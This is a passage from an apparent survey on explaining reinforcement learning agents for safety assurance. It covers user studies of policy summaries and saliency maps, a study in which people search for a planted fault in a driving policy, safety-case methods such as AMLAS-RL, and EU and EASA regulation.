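$|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. Suppose the van has four actions. If three are worth 8 and one is worth −92, the average is −17 and the state scores 25. If only one is worth 8 and three are worth −92, the average is −67 and the state scores 75. HIGHLIGHTS would give both states an importance of 100, although the second has three bad actions and the first has only one.

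Both rules rely on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong in the very situations a safety engineer most needs to see. If the van's network fails to detect a cyclist in a dark coat, it might value braking at 8 and accelerating at 7.9. The state would then have an importance of 0.1 and be left out of the summary. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise important states, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

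### Picking the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents estimated rewards from seven features of the game and did not use deep networks. They had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

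The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. The opening clips were especially misleading for the easiest pair, the best and worst agents. Several people rejected the best agent because it took risky turns early on. That was a mistake in this task because the better agent was the one with more points, so the experiment measured whether people could recognise skill rather than safety. A safety reviewer might have good reason to worry about risky turns.

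In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV produced more correct choices than the basic version for the hardest pair. For the easiest pair, it raised people's confidence without detectably improving their choices, which may have had little room to improve. By contrast, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

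Summaries of two very different agents can also look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may behave similarly in the states that count as important for both, even if one is much worse elsewhere. Someone choosing between two van policies may find it more useful to see the moments when the policies would act differently.

### When would people take control?

Huang and colleagues hoped that critical states would help people decide whether to use a policy and when to take control from it. They first studied how 72 Mechanical Turk participants reacted to errors in handmade summaries of a Pong policy. One group saw only correct critical states, and others saw a summary with a single error. Another group saw no states and was told only that the policy won 95% of its games.

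Trust ratings fell clearly when a picture showed the paddle making a wrong move, but not when the summary left out an important kind of state, such as a ball coming from above. People who saw a summary with a missing or unnecessary state said slightly more often that they would take control, but the difference could easily be chance. The lack of a clear response to missing states is worrying for safety, because a missing state may be the only sign that a policy has failed to learn something.

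The main study used two neural-network policies that steered a car on a simulated motorway. The better one crashed about once in 700 time steps and the worse one about once in 640, but the worse one also failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty Mechanical Turk participants each judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states per policy, another saw ten random states, and the third watched each policy drive for a minute. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in traffic situations they had seen at the start of the study.

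Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy. That group also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the researchers had asked only about trust, they might have missed the effect.

The same group was also less willing than the others to take control from either policy, including the worse one. Huang and colleagues present the extra trust as a benefit, but it could also be dangerous. Suppose one van policy fails in 5 of every 100 hazardous moments and another in 10. If people choose between them at random and correct 60% of the failures by taking control, an average of $7.5\times0.4=3$ failures go uncorrected. Now suppose a summary raises the share of correct choices to 80% but lowers the share of corrected failures to 40%. The number of uncorrected failures becomes

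$$(0.8\times5+0.2\times10)\times0.6=3.6$$

Explanations could help people choose the safer agent more often and still leave them less safe overall. The study can't show whether this happened, because participants only rated what they would do and never had to prevent a crash.

### Adding saliency maps

Saliency maps might help people compare agents even though, as an earlier section explained, they describe a network's computation poorly. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* reports a small survey in which 31 university students watched two agents play Breakout. One agent had learned to rely on extra "hint" pixels on the screen. After watching ordinary video, 67.7% of the students thought this agent mainly used the ball. After watching the same video with saliency maps, 67.7% correctly identified the hint pixels. The survey had no comparison group that watched the video twice without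 the maps, so some of the improvement could have come from the second viewing.

A larger experiment in 2021 separated the effect of the maps from the effect of the clips. The researchers trained three deep networks to play Pac-Man with different rewards. One learned from the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. They divided 133 Mechanical Turk participants into four groups that saw random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps. For these agents, the researchers measured a state's importance as the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, because the networks' estimates for the worst actions were unreliable.

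The participants again had to choose the agent that scored more points. The table shows how often they were right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

Without maps, the better clips made a statistically significant difference. Adding maps didn't, although the gain from adding them to random clips was close to significant. Better clips also helped people name the objects that mattered most to each agent, while maps made no significant difference. People who saw both better clips and maps described the agents' strategies somewhat more accurately, but this could also be due to chance.

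Most participants never mentioned the maps when they explained their choices, and in early trials some people misread them. They thought widely spread highlighting was the sign of a good agent because the agent seemed to be considering more information, when it hadn't yet learned which information was important. Among the 17 participants with more AI experience, those with maps did better than those without, but each group had only four or five people, so this result is only a reason to run a larger study.

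### Choosing the safer agent

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) asked people directly which of two agents was safer. Their explanations use two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of the risk of breaking a safety rule. Each explanation is a graph in which points represent groups of similar states and arrows represent the agent's actions. The two estimates appear beside each group. Where a separate safety policy can overrule the agent, a label on each arrow shows whether the agent or the safety policy usually made the decision.

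The agent had to reach a goal in a simulated space without hitting anything, while an attacker forced it to take harmful actions. The researchers compared an unprotected agent with versions protected by three methods. They recruited 270 second-year students and online workers and divided them into nine groups of 30. Each group saw one protection method and one type of explanation: the estimates alone, a graph without the estimates, or the full xSRL graph.

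People first predicted what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed. For protected agents, they answered 77.4% of these questions correctly with xSRL, 73.7% with the plain graph and 68.9% with the estimates alone. For unprotected agents, they answered 60.4% correctly with either xSRL or the plain graph, and 48.1% with the estimates alone. The next table shows how many people then identified the safer agent.

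| Protection method | Estimates alone | Plain graph | xSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL | 77% | 80% | 83% |
| Average | 70% | 84% | 81% |

Adding risk estimates to the graph therefore brought no overall benefit on the question closest to a deployment decision. Participants had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, so they could have answered correctly from the videos alone. No group saw only the videos, so it is hard to tell how much any of the explanations helped.

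The group in which only 40% picked the safer agent may have been overconfident, since Shefin and colleagues report high confidence for 52.6%. This evidence is weak because their text and table disagree about confidence, and none of the confidence figures corresponds to a whole number of people out of 30.

The graphs also weren't very accurate. For the protected agents, they predicted the agent's actual action only 32% to 34% of the time. People may answer questions about such a graph correctly and still be wrong about what the agent will do.

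### Searching for a planted fault

A summary gives the viewer no control over which moments appear. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a tool that lets people search recordings of a simulated car for the behaviour they want to see. A user chooses a starting situation, a final situation and a condition in between from menus. For example, someone might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind one at some point, and ends in lane 4. The tool translates this into a logical formula:

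$$(\text{lane 1}\wedge\text{behind})\;\wedge\;F\,\neg\text{behind}\;\wedge\;F\,G\,\text{lane 4}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", $F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from then on". The tool then finds recordings that satisfy the formula. Online participants without training in logic could usually match queries to clips and descriptions, and about 90% of answers were correct on four of the six questions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the middle condition.

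The researchers tested whether the tool helps people find faults by planting one. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then it started trying to hit other cars. The participants were thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. They knew that something triggered the change and had to find out what it was. Eight used the search tool and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips.

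Four of the eight search users identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five others. On a scale from 0 to 3, the search users' average score rose from 1.0 for their first guesses to 1.9 for their final answers. The HIGHLIGHTS users' average fell from 2.0 to 1.4, although they watched more clips. Three of them rejected the correct answer for a more general one that was only partly right.

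The study is too small to establish that searching is better. If the tools were equally good, the search group would still get at least four of the five successes by chance about 32% of the time. The researchers' observations of the sessions are more informative. Search users could test a suspicion by asking for clips containing the suspected trigger, and most of them changed their first guess after doing so. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to appear. However, a search tool can't reveal a fault that never occurred in the recordings, and a real reviewer wouldn't know in advance that the agent had a fault.

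### Would safety engineers do better?

None of these experiments tested the people who would normally approve a safety-critical system. Vouros distinguishes developers, who need to understand how an algorithm works internally, from operators, who need to know why a system made a particular decision and when to take control. Online workers with a few minutes of training may resemble a van's passengers more than its engineers. Engineers have more time and knowledge and can run their own tests, so they may get more out of a technical explanation, but they could also become too confident in a familiar method.

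Some explanation tools are designed for experts. In *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning for aircraft separation assurance* (2022), Guo, Zhou and Wei designed decision trees for air traffic controllers and saliency maps for certification agencies. They evaluated both on case studies in a traffic simulator and judged the explanations reasonable, but this does not show whether controllers who see them notice more of the system's mistakes.

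A better test could borrow from existing designs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial that includes a group given no explanation and measures how well people recognise the causes of failures separately from their trust and satisfaction. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) had people predict an agent's actions in states left out of the summary, which makes it harder to succeed just by remembering the clips.

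A company could run such a test on its own reviewers by giving them a mixture of sound and deliberately faulty policies, with and without explanations, and counting how many of each they approve. It has to count both, because reviewers who reject everything would also catch every fault. The test would need a fairly large number of policies. Even if reviewers rejected all 30 faulty policies in a test, they might still approve up to 10% of such policies in future, by the $3/n$ rule.

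## How does partial understanding enter a safety case and a deployment decision?

A reviewer deciding whether to approve the van will receive test results, proofs and perhaps some findings about its network. The safety case is the argument that connects this evidence to the decision. Partial understanding of the network usually serves as supporting evidence, and it is more useful for finding gaps in the case than for closing them.

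### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three building blocks of a safety case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement, such as "the van stops at every stop sign in its operating domain". *Evidence*, such as a test or a proof, establishes facts. An *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Engineers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence.

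Suppose the evidence is that the van stopped at all 60,000 stop signs in a simulation, and the argument is that the simulated junctions resemble the real ones. If engineers then examine the network and discover that the van stops because of the white line on the road, the test results are still correct, but the argument no longer supports the claim at junctions without a line.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, puts the requirement in a form close to this:

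$$P(G\mid A)\ge AC$$

$A$ is the set of assumptions about the operating domain, $G$ is the behaviour the system guarantees, and $AC$ is the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantee holds. For the van, $A$ might include dry weather and $G$ might be stopping before the junction. The actual probability that $G$ holds depends on how often each situation occurs. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly for a complex environment, so a measured failure rate is only an approximation.

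Burton argues that such measurements will typically not be enough and that engineers also need evidence about the model's weaknesses. This evidence can come from targeted tests, formal verification or examining the features inside a network. The framework was written for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but Burton expects that it can be adapted to reinforcement learning.

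### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS is a method for building the safety case for a machine-learned component alongside the component itself. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The paper's example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones.

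1. *Safety scoping.* Engineers describe the system and its operating domain and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet. The vehicle has to reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions. It may spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones and may hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. *Safety requirements.* Engineers turn these into requirements that developers can build and test against. For an object detector, they might limit the error on each image. A policy's safety depends on sequences of actions, so its requirements stay closer to those for the whole system. The vehicle's needed no translation, because the network controls all of its movement.
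3. *Data management.* A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data, so the team writes plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of collecting a dataset. The simulator must match the real dynamics and cover the operating domain. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers can't see while they work.
4. *Model learning.* Developers design the reward, train one or more policies and run the internal tests. The vehicle's policy receives 48 sensor readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. Its reward favours getting closer to the goal, with penalties for entering unsafe zones and hitting the obstacle.
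5. *Verification.* The independent team checks the chosen policy against the requirements, especially in situations where it might be unsafe.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers test the policy inside the complete system. They also log its errors, along with the sequence of states that led to each one.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. In Stage 5, the verification team ran 500 missions with everything in random positions and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They used another 5,000 missions to build a Markov chain that tracked the vehicle's status, remaining energy, and distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. A model checker used the chain to calculate the probability of reaching the goal with energy left, the probability of hitting the obstacle, and the expected time in unsafe zones.

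| | Requirement | Developers' tests | General verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to Stage 3 to reconsider the training and testing plans, so this policy was not deployed.

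The published formulas mistakenly swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, and they subtract penalties that are already negative. Taken literally, they would reward collisions and require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The text makes the intention clear, but a reviewer of a real safety case would need to check whether the software used the published formulas or the intended ones.

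### What the vehicle's tests leave open

The general pass is uncertain because a result of 60.8% over 500 missions is consistent with a true success rate from about 56.5% to 65%. If the true rate were 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 missions to show with 95% confidence that it is above 60%. The difference between 60.8% and 57.6% could also easily be due to chance. The roughly 50% increase in time spent in unsafe zones is a clearer warning, although the paper doesn't report how much that time varied between missions.

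The requirement on unsafe zones also limits the time spent there in each mission, but the team measured the average across missions. If half the missions spent 1 timestep in unsafe zones and the other half spent 30, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would still break the limit. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the claim, even for the general tests.

The model checking adds less here than it did for the taxi policy described earlier, where the researchers had an exact model of the environment. Imrie and colleagues estimated their chain from missions driven by the same policy in the same simulator, so its results unsurprisingly agree with the tests. They recommend checking whether such a simplified model still captures the important parts of the system.

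All this behavioural evidence shows that the vehicle has trouble near the obstacle, but not why. The policy might hardly use its obstacle sensors, it might avoid the obstacle by driving into unsafe zones, or it might turn away and then take too long to reach the goal. Each problem would need a different remedy. The low collision rate doesn't show that the policy uses its obstacle sensors, because the obstacle is small and randomly placed, so a vehicle that ignored it might also miss it in most missions. The paper has no such vehicle for comparison.

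An engineer could narrow this down by changing some of the policy's inputs. Sixteen of the 48 inputs measure the distance to the obstacle in different directions. The engineer could take recorded moments near the obstacle, replace those 16 readings with ones from moments when it was far away, and see how much the wheel speeds change. If they hardly changed, the policy would be ignoring the obstacle. If they changed a lot, the engineer could look for the parts of the network that produce the change and see whether they also respond to unsafe zones.

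### Where findings from inside the network would fit

Stages 1 and 2 take place before the first policy exists, so findings about its internals can affect these stages only when the team returns to them. For instance, if the policy confused obstacles with unsafe zones, the team could add a requirement that it respond to each separately, or restrict the vehicle to areas without unsafe zones.

In Stage 3, developers can use a finding to decide what to vary in training and what to test. In Stage 4, it can help them choose between policies with similar scores. If two policies reach the goal in 61% of missions but only one responds to the obstacle sensors, they have a good reason to prefer that one. In Stage 5, the verification team can use internal evidence to investigate failures, as in the intervention above. In Stage 6, engineers could record some of the network's activations in the error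 log, or monitor a signal that predicts trouble.

The development and verification teams need to stay separate. If the developers find a weakness, write a test for it and retrain the policy until it passes, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the weakness is fixed. The verification team should test for the same weakness with cases the developers haven't seen.

### A pattern for arguing that a system is interpretable

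An internal finding needs an argument of its own, because an explanation can be wrong, reach the wrong person or arrive too late. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable structure for it. The main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and three narrower claims support it:

- The method is right. It explains what the audience needs to know, and it is faithful enough to the model.
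- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right, so the audience can understand the explanation.

If the van crashes, an accident investigator needs a local explanation of the decision that led to the crash and may have weeks to study it. A remote operator needs a warning within seconds. The reviewer who approves deployment needs an explanation that covers the whole operating domain. A saliency map of the last camera image might give the investigator a lead, but it would not help the operator or the reviewer.

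Ward and Habli illustrate the pattern with DeepMind's 2018 system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in much the same order and can inspect the map next to each suggestion. Ward and Habli conclude that the system's logic is transparent, even though nobody has interpreted either network.

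This gives a real but limited understanding of the system. If the second network receives only the map, its diagnosis can't depend directly on anything the map leaves out, but it may use the map differently from a clinician. The Pong agents that made decisions from a readable list of objects had a similar intermediate step, and they still relied on the opponent's paddle. The map is therefore good evidence of what information passes between the networks, but not of why the second network chose a diagnosis.

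The claim about the method is usually the hardest to support. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a white paper by Delseny, Gabreau and other specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, lists explainability as one of seven main challenges for certification, though it covers only supervised learning. Explanation methods seldom come with a proof that their output is correct, so using one in a safety case adds another claim that needs evidence. Ward and Habli point to research showing that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead people. Such explanations may miss causal relationships, several quite different ones may fit equally well, and a small change in the input may produce a different one.

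How much an explanation method's unreliability matters depends on how engineers use the explanation. Suppose an unreliable method suggests that a self-driving van relies on white lines to stop, and tests then confirm that it fails to stop without them. The tests have shown the fault, even though the method that prompted them is unreliable. But if the same method suggests that the van doesn't rely on white lines, and the engineers therefore skip the tests, the van's safety depends on the method being right.

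### Should interpretability be a requirement?

Some researchers would allow only interpretable models in safety-critical tasks. One reason is Rudin and colleagues' point, described earlier, that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong. Another is that people who don't know what a policy relies on can't know in which conditions its test results stop applying. People may also need to explain an accident. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* distinguishes projects that must explain accidents for legal reasons from those where an accident would be unacceptable and engineers may need to predict the model's behaviour in advance.

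The other position is that interpretability is one source of evidence among several. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, studied a system that helps clinicians decide when to take patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explanations are valuable but can't assure safety by themselves. Explanations are particularly useful when nobody has written down exactly what the system should do, because clinicians can at least check whether its predictions depend on medically sensible factors. Jia and colleagues also say that developers should prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well as a black box.

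A blanket requirement for interpretability could make some systems less safe. The most readable of the modular networks described earlier were readable partly because they ignored obstacles. A rule that rewarded readability would have favoured them over policies that were harder to read but avoided more collisions. Such a rule could also lead companies to produce explanations that look convincing but are untested.

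The requirement makes more sense when attached to particular claims. If the claim is that the van will stop at signs in a new city because it recognises the signs themselves, the safety case needs evidence about what triggers the braking. If the claim is that a shield will block any action likely to cause a collision, the safety case mainly needs evidence about the shield and its model of the road. Hawkins and colleagues similarly allow lighter demands on a learned component when other components provide a backup.

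### From a finding to a decision

An extended version of the white-line example shows how engineers might use a finding. Suppose the van is allowed to fail to stop at no more than one in 10,000 junctions with stop signs, or 0.01%. In simulation it stopped at all 60,000 such junctions, which by the $3/n$ rule puts its failure rate below 0.005%. But every stop sign in the simulated city had a freshly painted line.

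While examining the network, an engineer finds a group of channels that somebody has labelled "stop sign". In edited images, the channels stay active when the engineer removes the sign and go quiet when the line disappears. The team then simulates 1,000 junctions with a sign but no line, and the van fails to stop at 300 of them. A survey of the real city shows that 2% of its junctions have lines too worn to see. If the van fails at 0.005% of the other junctions, its overall failure rate is

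$$0.98\times0.00005+0.02\times0.30\approx0.006$$

or 0.6%, about 60 times the limit. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the reliability of classifiers in a similar way. They combine information about how often different inputs occur in use with evidence of how robust the classifier is.

The team has several options:

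- *Narrow the operating domain.* The company could keep the van off streets with worn lines. Suppose its inspectors miss some worn lines, and let $w$ be the share of all the junctions on the van's routes where this happens. The failure rate is then about $0.00005+0.30\,w$, so to stay within the limit, $w$ can be no more than about one in 6,000. With 2% of the city's lines worn, the inspectors would have to find more than 99% of them. The van would also have to stay in the depot whenever snow covered the road.
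- *Add targeted tests.* The 1,000 simulated junctions measured the size of the problem. More tests could cover half-worn lines, temporary signs and lines hidden by parked cars. Tests don't make the van safer, but they help the team choose a remedy.
- *Remove an input.* This repaired the Pong agents, but the van's engineers can't delete the lines from a camera image without redesigning the system.
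- *Retrain.* The team could leave out the line at half of the training junctions. That would produce a new policy, which needs new tests. If it again stopped at 60,000 ordinary junctions, about 1,200 clean tests at junctions without lines would be enough to bring the estimate within the limit.
- *Monitor an internal signal.* A monitor could compare the channels with a map of stop signs and slow the van down when the map shows a sign but the channels are quiet. If it caught 95% of the failures at worn lines, the overall failure rate would still be about 0.035%. It would have to catch more than 99%.
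- *Refuse deployment.* Until one of the other options meets the limit, this is the only decision that the evidence supports.

In this example, the team would probably refuse deployment for now and retrain. It might allow trips on a few streets if inspectors could check the lines often enough. Without the finding, the company might have approved the van based on 60,000 clean tests.

Other findings support other decisions. The table lists some, along with a claim that each might tempt a company to make but doesn't justify.

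| Finding | Decision it can support | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| The policy depends on a condition that is missing in some places | Narrow the operating domain | The policy has no other weaknesses inside the new domain |
| One neuron responds to both cyclists and wet cobblestones | Test cyclists on wet cobblestones | Combinations that nobody tested are safe |
| The policy uses an input that merely correlates with the right one | Remove the input and retrain | The new policy can't exploit the same coincidence in another way |
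| Two things always appeared together in training | Separate them and retrain | Explanations of the old network also hold for the new one |
| An internal signal usually precedes a dangerous action | Monitor the signal | If the signal is quiet, the next action is safe |
| The policy ignores obstacles | Refuse deployment | A policy that responds to obstacles will avoid them |
| A search of part of the network found no fault | Search the rest, or rely on other safeguards | The network has no fault |

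Most of these findings reveal a problem, but a finding can also count in a policy's favour. If the channels became inactive when the sign disappeared and stayed active without the line, the team would have some reason to expect the van to stop at signs with worn lines. Even then, a reviewer should ask for the tests at junctions without lines, which would take little time.

### What European regulators expect

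Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must describe its accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and override or stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust its output too much.

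Neither article requires a complete account of a neural network. A company could use partial findings to meet some of these duties, for instance by warning in the instructions that the van may not stop where road markings are worn. An explanation that users can't understand would do little to meet them, even if it was faithful.

These requirements don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components for managing road traffic and supplying electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The EU postponed the rules through an amendment that received the Council's final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

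The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official EU standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, the EU had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for how much explanation is enough.

Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles. Instead, the EU is supposed to take their requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for this in aviation and published its first proposal in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on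 AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

EASA's draft guidance goes further than its proposed rules. In June 2026, the agency released a new version of its AI concept paper for consultation. The paper adds reinforcement learning and covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A company that wants to fly a learned policy can consult this draft, but EASA has no finished rules written for such policies.

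In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It also asks whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA's paper states a principle for AI-based tools in general that would suit explanation methods well. A tool may not need formal approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on unverified output in a safety-related activity, the tool needs approval to a standard that reflects the risk. Engineers could therefore use an unproven probe to suggest tests for the van, but they would need much stronger evidence for a probe that decided when the van should hand over control.

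### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for experiments. In its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, the US military research agency DARPA used the aircraft to test AI agents, including some trained by reinforcement learning. In April 2024, DARPA announced that agents had flown it in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

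Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, although DARPA said they didn't need to during the dogfights. The teams tested the agents in simulation before flying them, and began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to head-on encounters. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. DARPA's announcement described these precautions but didn't mention any examination of the networks' internals, so there is no public sign that the safety argument relied on interpreting the networks.

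The precautions supported the claim that these particular flights were safe enough with trained pilots on board, but couldn't establish that the agents would be safe alone. If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second, leaving the pilots very little time to notice a mistake and take control. Safety would then have depended largely on planning the encounters so that the aircraft kept their distance.
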